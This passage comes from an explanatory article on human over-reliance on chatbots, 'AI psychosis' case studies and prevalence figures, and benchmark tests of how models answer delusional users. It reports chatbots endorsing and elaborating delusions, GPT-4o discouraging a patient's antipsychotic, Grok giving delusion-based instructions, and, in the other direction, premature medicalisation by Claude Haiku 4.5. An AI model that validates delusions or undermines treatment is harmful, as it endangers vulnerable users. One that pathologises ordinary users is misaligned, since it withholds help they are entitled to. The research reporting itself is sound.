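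The links are modest. By a calculation from the published statistics, test scores account for about 5% of the variation in the students' ratings and 8% of the variation in reported use. They account for 10% of the variation in preferences among 1,006 Americans asked whether they would prefer an AI or a person to do five tasks, but only 0.5% of the variation in interest in AI products in a survey of 1,000 people. Careless answers may explain some of the link with reported use, because people who tick boxes at random will do badly on the test and also report using tools they have never opened.

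Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI find it magical when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. In their last study, the link reversed for tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, and people who knew more about AI were keener to hand those tasks to it.

In the survey of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy scores were slightly more interested in AI products, even though they rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. These studies measured interest and use, so they can't show whether people with low AI literacy follow wrong answers more often.

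AI literacy may also affect how people respond to warnings. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, telling participants about the risks of language models narrowed the gap in trust between those with low and high AI literacy. Only three of the study's ten tests of this general kind were significant, so the result needs to be replicated.

### Who follows a wrong answer

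In January 2026, Shaw and Nave reported experiments that separately measured how much people used a machine, trusted it and followed its answers. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. When people consulted it and it gave the wrong answer, they followed that answer 80% of the time.

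The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed for a person one standard deviation above average on each trait. Values above 1 mean the outcome was more likely, and an asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

| Trait | Consulting the chatbot | Following its wrong answer, once consulted | Solving the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | × 1.64 | × 3.47 | × 0.36 |
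| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | × 0.65 | × 0.74* | × 1.86 |
| Score on a short reasoning test | × 0.70* | × 0.23 | × 1.96 |

These figures imply that someone who would otherwise follow a wrong answer 80% of the time would follow one about 93% of the time if their trust were one standard deviation higher, and about 48% of the time if their reasoning score were one standard deviation higher.

People who enjoy thinking seem to have avoided the chatbot's mistakes mainly by not consulting it. Once they had consulted it, they were not clearly better at rejecting its mistakes. This may be why Jones and colleagues found only a small advantage for such people, since participants in that study had no choice about receiving advice.

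The second experiment, with 485 people, confirmed only part of this. Higher trust again predicted following the chatbot, with odds about 2.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. Reasoning scores did not predict whether people used the chatbot or followed it. But this analysis measured a different outcome, combining the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Good reasoners should accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, so the two effects could cancel out.

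The result for trust is also weakened by the fact that participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, when those who had just accepted the chatbot's answers may have been inclined to say they trusted it. Some of the link could therefore exist because accepting the answers led people to report more trust. In the event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought AI was generally helpful for planning asked for its advice more often, but did not follow it more closely. Those who said they used AI more often in everyday life did follow the advice more closely, though they did not ask for it more often.

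Distrusting all AI doesn't solve the problem, because a person who ignored Shaw and Nave's chatbot also missed its correct answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have studied under-reliance less, although it can do as much harm as over-reliance.

### Knowledge, confidence and age

People who called themselves knowledgeable about a subject were little better at spotting bad advice in the experiments by Steyvers and Jones. Being fairly sure of the answer to the particular question did more to protect Jones's participants from false arguments. Experts can also trust advice too little, as Logg's national security professionals did when they ignored useful advice.

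*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment in which people whose self-confidence more closely matched their accuracy relied on AI more sensibly. The paper also suggests that a fluent explanation can make readers feel they understand the subject themselves. For example, a user who reads a chatbot's clear account of how spyware works may feel able to recognise it on their own phone, and mistake their agreement with the chatbot for an independent judgement.

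Attitudes unrelated to technology may matter too. Lee's participants who believed in the paranormal rated invented AI predictions as more valid. There is much less evidence on age. Jones and colleagues used older participants in their fourth experiment, but they also changed the model and the advisers, so comparing it with the earlier experiments doesn't reliably show the effect of age.

### Psychosis in hospital records

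Laboratory experiments leave out people who are seriously ill. People with *psychosis* lose touch with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. Journalists, and now some psychiatrists, use "AI psychosis" to describe psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that the term is a description and not an established diagnosis.

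The largest search for such cases is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), published in October. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, read the notes they found, and sorted 73 patients into three groups:

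| | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes | AI in a delusion, no recorded chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 16 (94%) | 24 (86%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |

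The researchers labelled the first group "AI psychosis". Their most widely reported finding is that 61% of this group were in a first episode. To calculate the share of first episodes that involve a chatbot, they would also need to know how many first-episode patients had no such involvement.

A person can have years of depression or anxiety before a first psychotic episode, so the 61% of patients who were in their first episode had not necessarily been mentally healthy before it. Since 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had one, unless the records counted drugs started during the episode itself. By the same arithmetic, at least five of the 17 had already stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

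The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the subject of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in only three, all previously healthy. One patient fitted none of these categories. The researchers based their judgements on clinicians' notes rather than the conversations themselves, and they say that nobody has validated the categories clinically.

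*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) calls the condition "AI-induced psychosis", which goes further than the evidence. Bergson and colleagues conclude that the early phase of a psychotic illness may make people especially vulnerable. Their figures fit that conclusion, but another possible explanation is that clinicians ask new patients more about recent events, including chatbot use, and see no need to look for a trigger in long-standing patients.

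Timing is another weak clue. Of the 28 cases, 24 (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. But the months after the release made up 57% of the study period, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout.

Danish researchers had earlier searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, and in 11 of them the main problem was delusions. Others had problems such as suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The search also found 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

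Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that these cases are only a small part of the total. He is probably right that the records miss many cases, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. But the search could also have included people whom the chatbot did not harm, since a note only had to be compatible with harm. Notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

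### What the prevalence figures count

OpenAI has far more data than any hospital. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) puts this at 560,000 people a week.

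The estimate is based on signs in text, not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that finding most of the real cases means tolerating some false alarms, and that small changes in method can greatly change the result. Suppose that 500 in every million users really show such signs. A system that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else will flag 400 real cases and about 300 false ones, or 0.07% of users. This system would be very accurate by ordinary standards, but about 43% of its flags would be false alarms.

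The yearly figure also depends on whether the same people appear each week. It could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they do, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if they are all different. More importantly, the estimate doesn't show how many of these people became ill because of ChatGPT. With so many users, some will be psychotic or manic in any week, and some of those will write to ChatGPT about it.

Bergson and colleagues say their figure, 28 patients or 0.013% of those receiving mental health care, converges with OpenAI's. The comparison means little, because their figure counts patients whose chatbot use a clinician happened to write down over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts users flagged by software in a single week. The 38 Danish patients make up 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched, the same as OpenAI's figure, but this is also a coincidence, because the 38 include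 people with eating disorders.

Cases from support groups, lawsuits and journalists are even less useful for estimating rates. People join a support group because they were harmed, and nobody counts the users who had similar conversations and were fine. Journalists also have good reason to prefer people with no psychiatric history, because their stories are more surprising, so news reports probably overstate the share of cases that involve such people.

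Clinicians' own counts have the same problem. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* describes a forensic psychiatrist in California who evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in a year and found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two. That is about 7% of a very unusual caseload, so the rate can't be applied to chatbot users in general. The article also mentions a psychologist at Vanderbilt with seven patients whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of them may be among Bergson's 28, so adding the seven to the 28 could count some people twice.

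To calculate a rate, researchers also need to know how many patients use chatbots. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), about 25% to 50% of respondents in various surveys use chatbots for their mental health, but hardly anyone has measured this among psychiatric patients. If half of young patients with psychosis talk to a chatbot every day, many will use one in the weeks before a crisis, even if chatbots have no effect on them.

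### Whether chatbots cause delusions

Chatbots might cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen delusions that were already forming. Or they might only supply the content of an illness that would have developed anyway.

The best clinical support for the first possibility comes from patients with no earlier illness and no other obvious cause. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, August 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. He and his family had no history of mental illness, and he had taken no drugs. He then began asking it for advice about himself, and over eight weeks he developed severe *mania*, a state of extreme energy and elation.

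The man believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and that his method of predicting the stock market would protect Europe from the tariffs the US imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He recovered after hospital treatment, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

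*New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a group of psychiatrists have proposed an "amplification spiral" to explain how chatbots might contribute to delusions. A chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, tailors its replies to them and avoids contradicting them. People had delusions about technology long before chatbots, but a patient who thought the television was sending them messages could not ask it what the messages meant. The psychiatrists argue that chatbots may help to create the content of a delusion.

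However, a first manic episode often begins in early adulthood, and having no earlier episodes doesn't rule one out. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less, has more ideas and talks more, so the long hours with ChatGPT could have been an early symptom. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but a single case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

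There is more evidence that chatbots worsen existing delusions, which Bergson and colleagues judged had happened in 18 of their 28 cases. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. A clinic diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication, but after six weeks he had improved little and had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. It was not the original cause of his illness, since the diagnosis came first, but he might have responded poorly to the medication even without the chatbot.

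A chatbot can also make an illness worse by turning someone against treatment. Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his thirties, went to an emergency department in a manic state after a week of long conversations with GPT-4o. When doctors prescribed an antipsychotic, he refused it and cited the chatbot's advice. In the transcript, the chatbot discouraged the drug and told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." It also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan.

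The same case supports the view that chatbots mainly supply the content of delusions. The man's symptoms began after he took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, and Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause. Without ChatGPT, he might have been just as manic but not convinced that his brain had a special link with AI. Bergson's figures also support this view. The records contained as many patients with delusions about AI and no known chatbot use as patients whose chatbot use had made them worse, which suggests that people can have delusions about AI without talking to a chatbot.

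All three explanations could be right about different people. To find out how often each applies, researchers would have to compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all, starting before anyone has symptoms:

| If chatbots mostly | New cases among heavy users | Course of the illness in those who fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| create delusions | More than among similar people | Could be of any severity |
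| worsen delusions already forming | About the same number of people with first symptoms | Longer or more severe |
| supply the content | About the same | About the same, with more delusions about AI |

Researchers would need to record early symptoms as well as diagnoses, because a chatbot that worsened mild symptoms would also increase the number of diagnoses. They would also need the chat logs, to see whether heavy use began before the first strange belief.

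Researchers could not ethically assign people to a chatbot they expected to make them delusional. But a company that had built a less sycophantic model could give it to a random half of users first and compare signs of psychosis in the two halves. This would show whether sycophancy does harm, but not whether the new model also does some harm.

A planned study at South London and Maudsley, a British mental health service, will search anonymised records to see how often patients use chatbots and whether use appears linked to psychotic symptoms. It should help with the missing denominator, but like the American and Danish studies, it depends on what clinicians chose to write down.

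### Isolation, grief, lost sleep and heavy use

Many of the cases involve similar circumstances, such as isolation and grief. Hourican was alone, grieving and talking to Ani for hours a day. Shah and Morrin's patient had slept about five hours in six nights, had gambling debts, and was still troubled by a parent's death a few years earlier. The 19-year-old spent his evenings alone.

Isolation, grief and lack of sleep could each plausibly increase the risk of over-trust. A person who sees nobody has only the chatbot's response to a strange idea, and grief may make someone want the idea to be true. Lack of sleep can itself trigger mania, and a chatbot will keep responding at any hour.

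*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may all come before a crisis. These may make people more likely to over-trust a chatbot, but each could also be an early sign of illness or a result of the conversations. People who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from friends, for example. The paper also cites surveys linking heavier chatbot use to worse mental health, but lonely and distressed people have more reason to use a chatbot.

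Many people are bereaved, sleep badly or live alone, and few become psychotic, so none of these circumstances predicts which user will come to harm. They may still help relatives and doctors notice a change, for example if someone who used to sleep well is now up all night with a chatbot.

### Over-trust and delusion

The difference between a student who accepts a wrong answer to a puzzle and Hourican at his kitchen table may be only one of degree. Some of what patients report supports this. Shah and Morrin's patient said that he had used AI reliably at home and at work for years, and so came to trust it. He seems to have extended that trust from everyday tasks to questions about his own mind.

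But the two differ in how people respond to evidence. Jones's students relied less on a bad adviser once they saw the right answers, whereas a delusion by definition persists despite contrary evidence. Some of the beliefs in the reported cases may never have been delusions in the strict sense. Brooks gave up his theory after a second chatbot dismissed it, and Hourican recovered after reading about people like himself. But Taka's delusions grew worse after he stopped using ChatGPT.

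A person can also have a delusion about AI without trusting it. Someone convinced that ChatGPT is spying on them, for example, is unlikely to take its advice. Mania also involves racing thoughts, rapid speech and very little need for sleep, which giving advice too much weight doesn't explain.

If over-trust and delusion lay on one scale, the people who most readily follow wrong advice in experiments would be the most likely to develop delusions later. The studies described here can't test this, because the laboratory researchers did not track participants to see who became ill, and the hospital researchers did not measure how readily patients followed wrong answers. A study that could test it would have to track a very large number of people for years, since few would develop psychosis.

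## What reduces belief in claims a chatbot cannot check

People who ignored everything a chatbot told them would avoid all its false claims but also lose its good advice. A measure improves judgement only if it makes people reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting just as much of the right advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting on-screen advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one version, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong. People over-relied less with the first version, but the gap between the two rates was about 12 points, compared with 13 for the second, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Across the experiment, people overrode right advice more than twice as many times as wrong advice.

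### Warnings and teaching

The simplest measure is a notice that the machine can be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three measures on two sets of difficult questions. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen improved appropriate reliance the most, but only on questions from the American law-school entrance test. Highlighting words with high model uncertainty and removing the direct answer both reduced over-reliance, but neither improved reliance overall, and both took up more of people's time.

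There is less evidence on teaching people about AI. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI used it less. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* found that telling people about the risks of language models narrowed a gap in trust. Neither result shows that teaching people about AI helps them spot wrong answers or bad advice.

A general warning that chatbots make mistakes may also fail to address personal claims. A user who reads it may think of wrong dates and bad sums, and still assume that the chatbot has some way of getting information about their phone. It might help more to teach people that a chatbot without tools, files or stored memories has no information about them beyond what they have typed. They could then ignore its claims about who is watching them and still use its advice on how to look for spyware. The experiments described here didn't test such a lesson.

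### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think about a question before they see the machine's answer. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to do something first, such as give their own answer or wait. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient:

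| | No AI | Advice straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI did even better on those questions. Accuracy across all the questions hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so accuracy on the rest appears to have fallen, from roughly 72% to 67%. This suggests that people also rejected some good advice.

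The benefit was less certain for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Among people who do enjoy it, the share rose from 2% to 11%.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such measures made automation bias worse.

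Thinking first is also unlikely to help someone who already suspects surveillance. If they write down "I think he's tracking me" and the chatbot agrees, they will see no reason to check further because the two answers match.

### Help that people can check

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

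The law-school and visual-puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues show why researchers should report right and wrong advice separately:

| Task and help | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic, with the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic, with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic, with the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
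| Visual puzzles, with the AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, with the AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |

The AI's explanations of logic questions helped participants judge both its right and its wrong answers better. Its probabilities seem to have made them somewhat more sceptical of both. With the visual puzzles, the rate of correction was lowest when the AI gave explanations, though the differences between kinds of help could be due to chance.

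Links to sources may also help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources led people to accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Users can follow a link to confirm that a spyware product exists and learn how to look for it, but no web page will show whether someone has installed it on their phone.

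### Asking "are you sure?"

Many people check a chatbot's claim by asking whether it is sure, as Brooks did more than 50 times. The answer adds no information about the user's life, and the chatbot's own earlier replies can determine it. Mehta and colleagues found that these earlier replies were the strongest influence keeping delusional content going.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes experiments in which models answered a question, were shown an opposing answer attributed to another model, and could then change their answers. The models were too confident in their first answers but lost too much confidence when criticised. A chatbot may therefore stand by a false warning or withdraw a true one when a user challenges it, and the user cannot tell from its response whether the warning was true.

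Starting a new conversation removes the first influence. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots the same worrying messages, with and without a long delusional conversation before them. Human raters scored the risk in each reply from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's replies averaged 0.77 with no earlier conversation and 2.12 after the full one. When the user asked at the end of the full conversation whether he might be unwell, GPT-4o told him "we are on the right track."

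But starting a new conversation does not always make replies safer. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 without any earlier messages. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave safer replies when they had the earlier conversation, because it contained signs that the user was ill. Someone who starts again may also want to turn off stored memories and ask an open question, such as what might make a battery drain quickly, because a question like "Is he spying on me?" invites agreement.

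Consulting a second chatbot may end a false belief, as consulting Gemini did for Brooks. But Nicholls and colleagues warn that people who want agreement may move to a more permissive chatbot. The second chatbot would also rely on the same description of the phone that the first one did.

A trusted friend can add information by looking at the phone, may know the former partner, and might notice that the user hasn't slept. The friend must be someone who couldn't be doing the monitoring. But a friend may be less convincing than the chatbot. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants found the chatbot more convincing than human advisers. It also shared more facts and gave its opinion and reasons more often. The advisers were strangers, so people may listen more to a friend.

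The best check is usually a physical test of the claim. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a phone has spyware, and an examiner finds spyware on 90% of infected phones but wrongly reports it on 2% of clean ones. If the examiner finds nothing, the chance of spyware falls to about 0.5%. If they report spyware, it rises to about 70%. A chatbot's second opinion leaves the chance at 5%. Even a good test checks only one claim, though. For example, a former partner who knows the user's email password can read their messages without putting anything on the phone.

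### Five chatbots and a delusional user

Users who are frightened or unwell may not run any of these checks, so the chatbot's replies matter a great deal. Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher play "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Lee talked to an early version of GPT-5 for 116 turns, and its replies increasingly supported his delusion. The researchers then gave each of the five models none, 50 or all of these turns, presented as its own earlier conversation, followed by one of 16 test messages, such as Lee saying he wants to stop his psychiatric medication.

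The risk score combines ratings for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score combines ratings for challenging the delusion, showing concern, calming things down, and pointing Lee to outside help.

| Model | Risk (0–3) | Safety (0–3) | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Joined in, added new details and gave instructions |
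| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Accepted the delusion but discouraged some dangerous acts |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Accepted the delusion and added less of its own |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Stopped the story and warmly urged Lee to seek help |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Treated Lee's earlier messages as signs of illness |

Advice that looks responsible can still strengthen a false belief if the reason given for it treats the belief as true. With 50 turns of history, Gemini told Lee to keep taking his medication, saying this would protect his ability to record glitches in the simulation. Similarly, a chatbot might tell a frightened user not to confront the men in the van because they are trained killers. The user might stay indoors that night, but would be more convinced that the men were real.

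The safer models also corrected what "they" had said earlier. GPT-5.2 told Lee it should have redirected him sooner and added, "That's on me, and I'm sorry for that." Nicholls and colleagues think such admissions make a change of position feel less like a betrayal, but they had no real users to test this on. Claude sometimes made mistakes too. After the full conversation, it told Lee in one reply that it wasn't denying his awakening was real.

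A model has difficulty leaving a role-play when it hasn't detected that the user is serious. Grok never asked Lee whether he was playing. Asking would be an easy improvement, though the researchers consider it only a partial solution.

The study used one invented user and usually one reply per test, and the companies have since released newer models. The delusion it tested also makes it limited evidence about surveillance claims. A chatbot can reasonably tell anyone that they have no special power to edit reality, but some people really are being followed, so it can't tell everyone that they aren't.

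### Tests of newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had newer models write the next reply to excerpts from the real chats of 18 users who had come to harm. Another model judged the replies. Delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, appeared in 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

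The fall from 86.2% exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked excerpts where the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when it generated new ones. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large, and is a fairer measure of OpenAI's improvement.

When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 became safer with more context. One possible reason is that Lee's conversation contained obvious signs of illness, while such signs may be harder to notice among hundreds of messages from a real chat.

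In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues simulated 4,200 conversations with six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, while the other four, whose weights anyone can download, did so in 41% to 61%. Telling those four models to assess the user's distress before replying did not lower their rates. Telling them to check for delusional beliefs and then write a recommendation for how to respond was the only instruction that clearly did. The researchers did not test beliefs about persecution.

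In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing how chatbots respond to a fear of surveillance. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in the voice of an isolated, sleepless user who asked increasingly suspicious questions about technology. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never treated the messages as a possible sign of illness. GPT-4o did so on day 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot.

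### What the companies have changed

OpenAI withdrew an especially sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025 and retired the model in 2026. According to Nicholls and colleagues, OpenAI also says that later versions of GPT-5 respond better to mental health problems and emotional dependence. Anthropic tests whether its models encourage delusions, and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than the previous generation. Nicholls and colleagues describe no comparable effort at xAI, which they say has failed to adapt. They also cite former employees who allege that xAI's leaders equate safety with censorship.

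The outside tests broadly fit these accounts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models did much better than their older ones, while Grok 4.20 improved the least on the original chats of any model that Moore and colleagues tested.

But these tests may not match what users see. Researchers usually send messages to a model directly, while the public uses an app with extra instructions and stored memories. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit, compared the two. Nicholls and colleagues report that it found differences, and that one model's safety behaviour reversed when the auditors retested it two months later. A company can change a model without telling anyone, so a good result may soon be out of date.

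### Users who really are in danger

The main objection to making chatbots more sceptical is that some users do have a stalker, or a partner who reads their messages. A chatbot that treats every such fear as a symptom could persuade a victim to ignore real danger. It would also be making a claim about the user's life that it cannot check.

Some models treat a user's messages as a mental health problem too early, which Sterna and colleagues call "premature medicalization". In Sterna's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 began doing this on day 3, when the user had described only mild oddities. It told the user to stop or limit their use of the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. A stalking victim may also be stressed, short of sleep and full of questions about their phone, so a model that reads only the messages may be unable to distinguish them from a user with a mental health problem.

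Automatic detection of delusions can produce both false alarms and misses. When Aquilina and colleagues tested whether models could identify delusional users, one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed. Another, OLMo-3-7B, missed 80% of the delusional messages.

Psychiatrists have a partial answer in what Aquilina and colleagues call "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging a person's distress without agreeing with the delusion. Because a chatbot has not assessed the person, as a clinician usually has, it should also allow that the fear may be justified.

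### A reply that fits both cases

Suppose a user writes that their phone battery drains quickly, that they have had odd text messages, and that they think a former partner is monitoring them. A chatbot with no tools could reply:

> That sounds frightening. I can't tell whether he is monitoring your phone, because I can see only what you've written here, not the phone or your accounts. Old batteries and busy apps often cause the problem you describe, but people do sometimes put spyware on a partner's phone. Using a device he has never had access to, you could check which devices are logged in to your email and phone accounts. A stalking or domestic abuse helpline can help you plan the next step and find someone to examine the phone. It's safer to talk to them before you delete anything, because deleting things could alert him or destroy evidence. Has he threatened you, or does he know things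 he could only have learned from your messages? If you think you're in danger now, I'd urge you to call the emergency services. If worry is keeping you awake, a doctor can help with that, whether or not anyone is monitoring you.

This reply is useful whether or not the former partner is spying. A victim learns how to look for evidence safely and who can help. A user who is mistaken gets other explanations for the battery and a check that may show there is nothing wrong. Either may need sleep, and suggesting a doctor doesn't require deciding that the fear is false. The studies described here didn't test such a reply on frightened people, so its effect on their beliefs is unknown.

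The chatbot also has to keep to this position. If the user comes back the next day and says the router is blinking, the chatbot still can't see who is monitoring them, and should say so again and ask what the account check found. If it earlier told the user that the former partner was definitely tracking them, it should say plainly that it had no evidence for that. If an examiner has found nothing on the phone, the chatbot can explain that spyware is now much less likely, but that the examination would not have revealed a stolen password.
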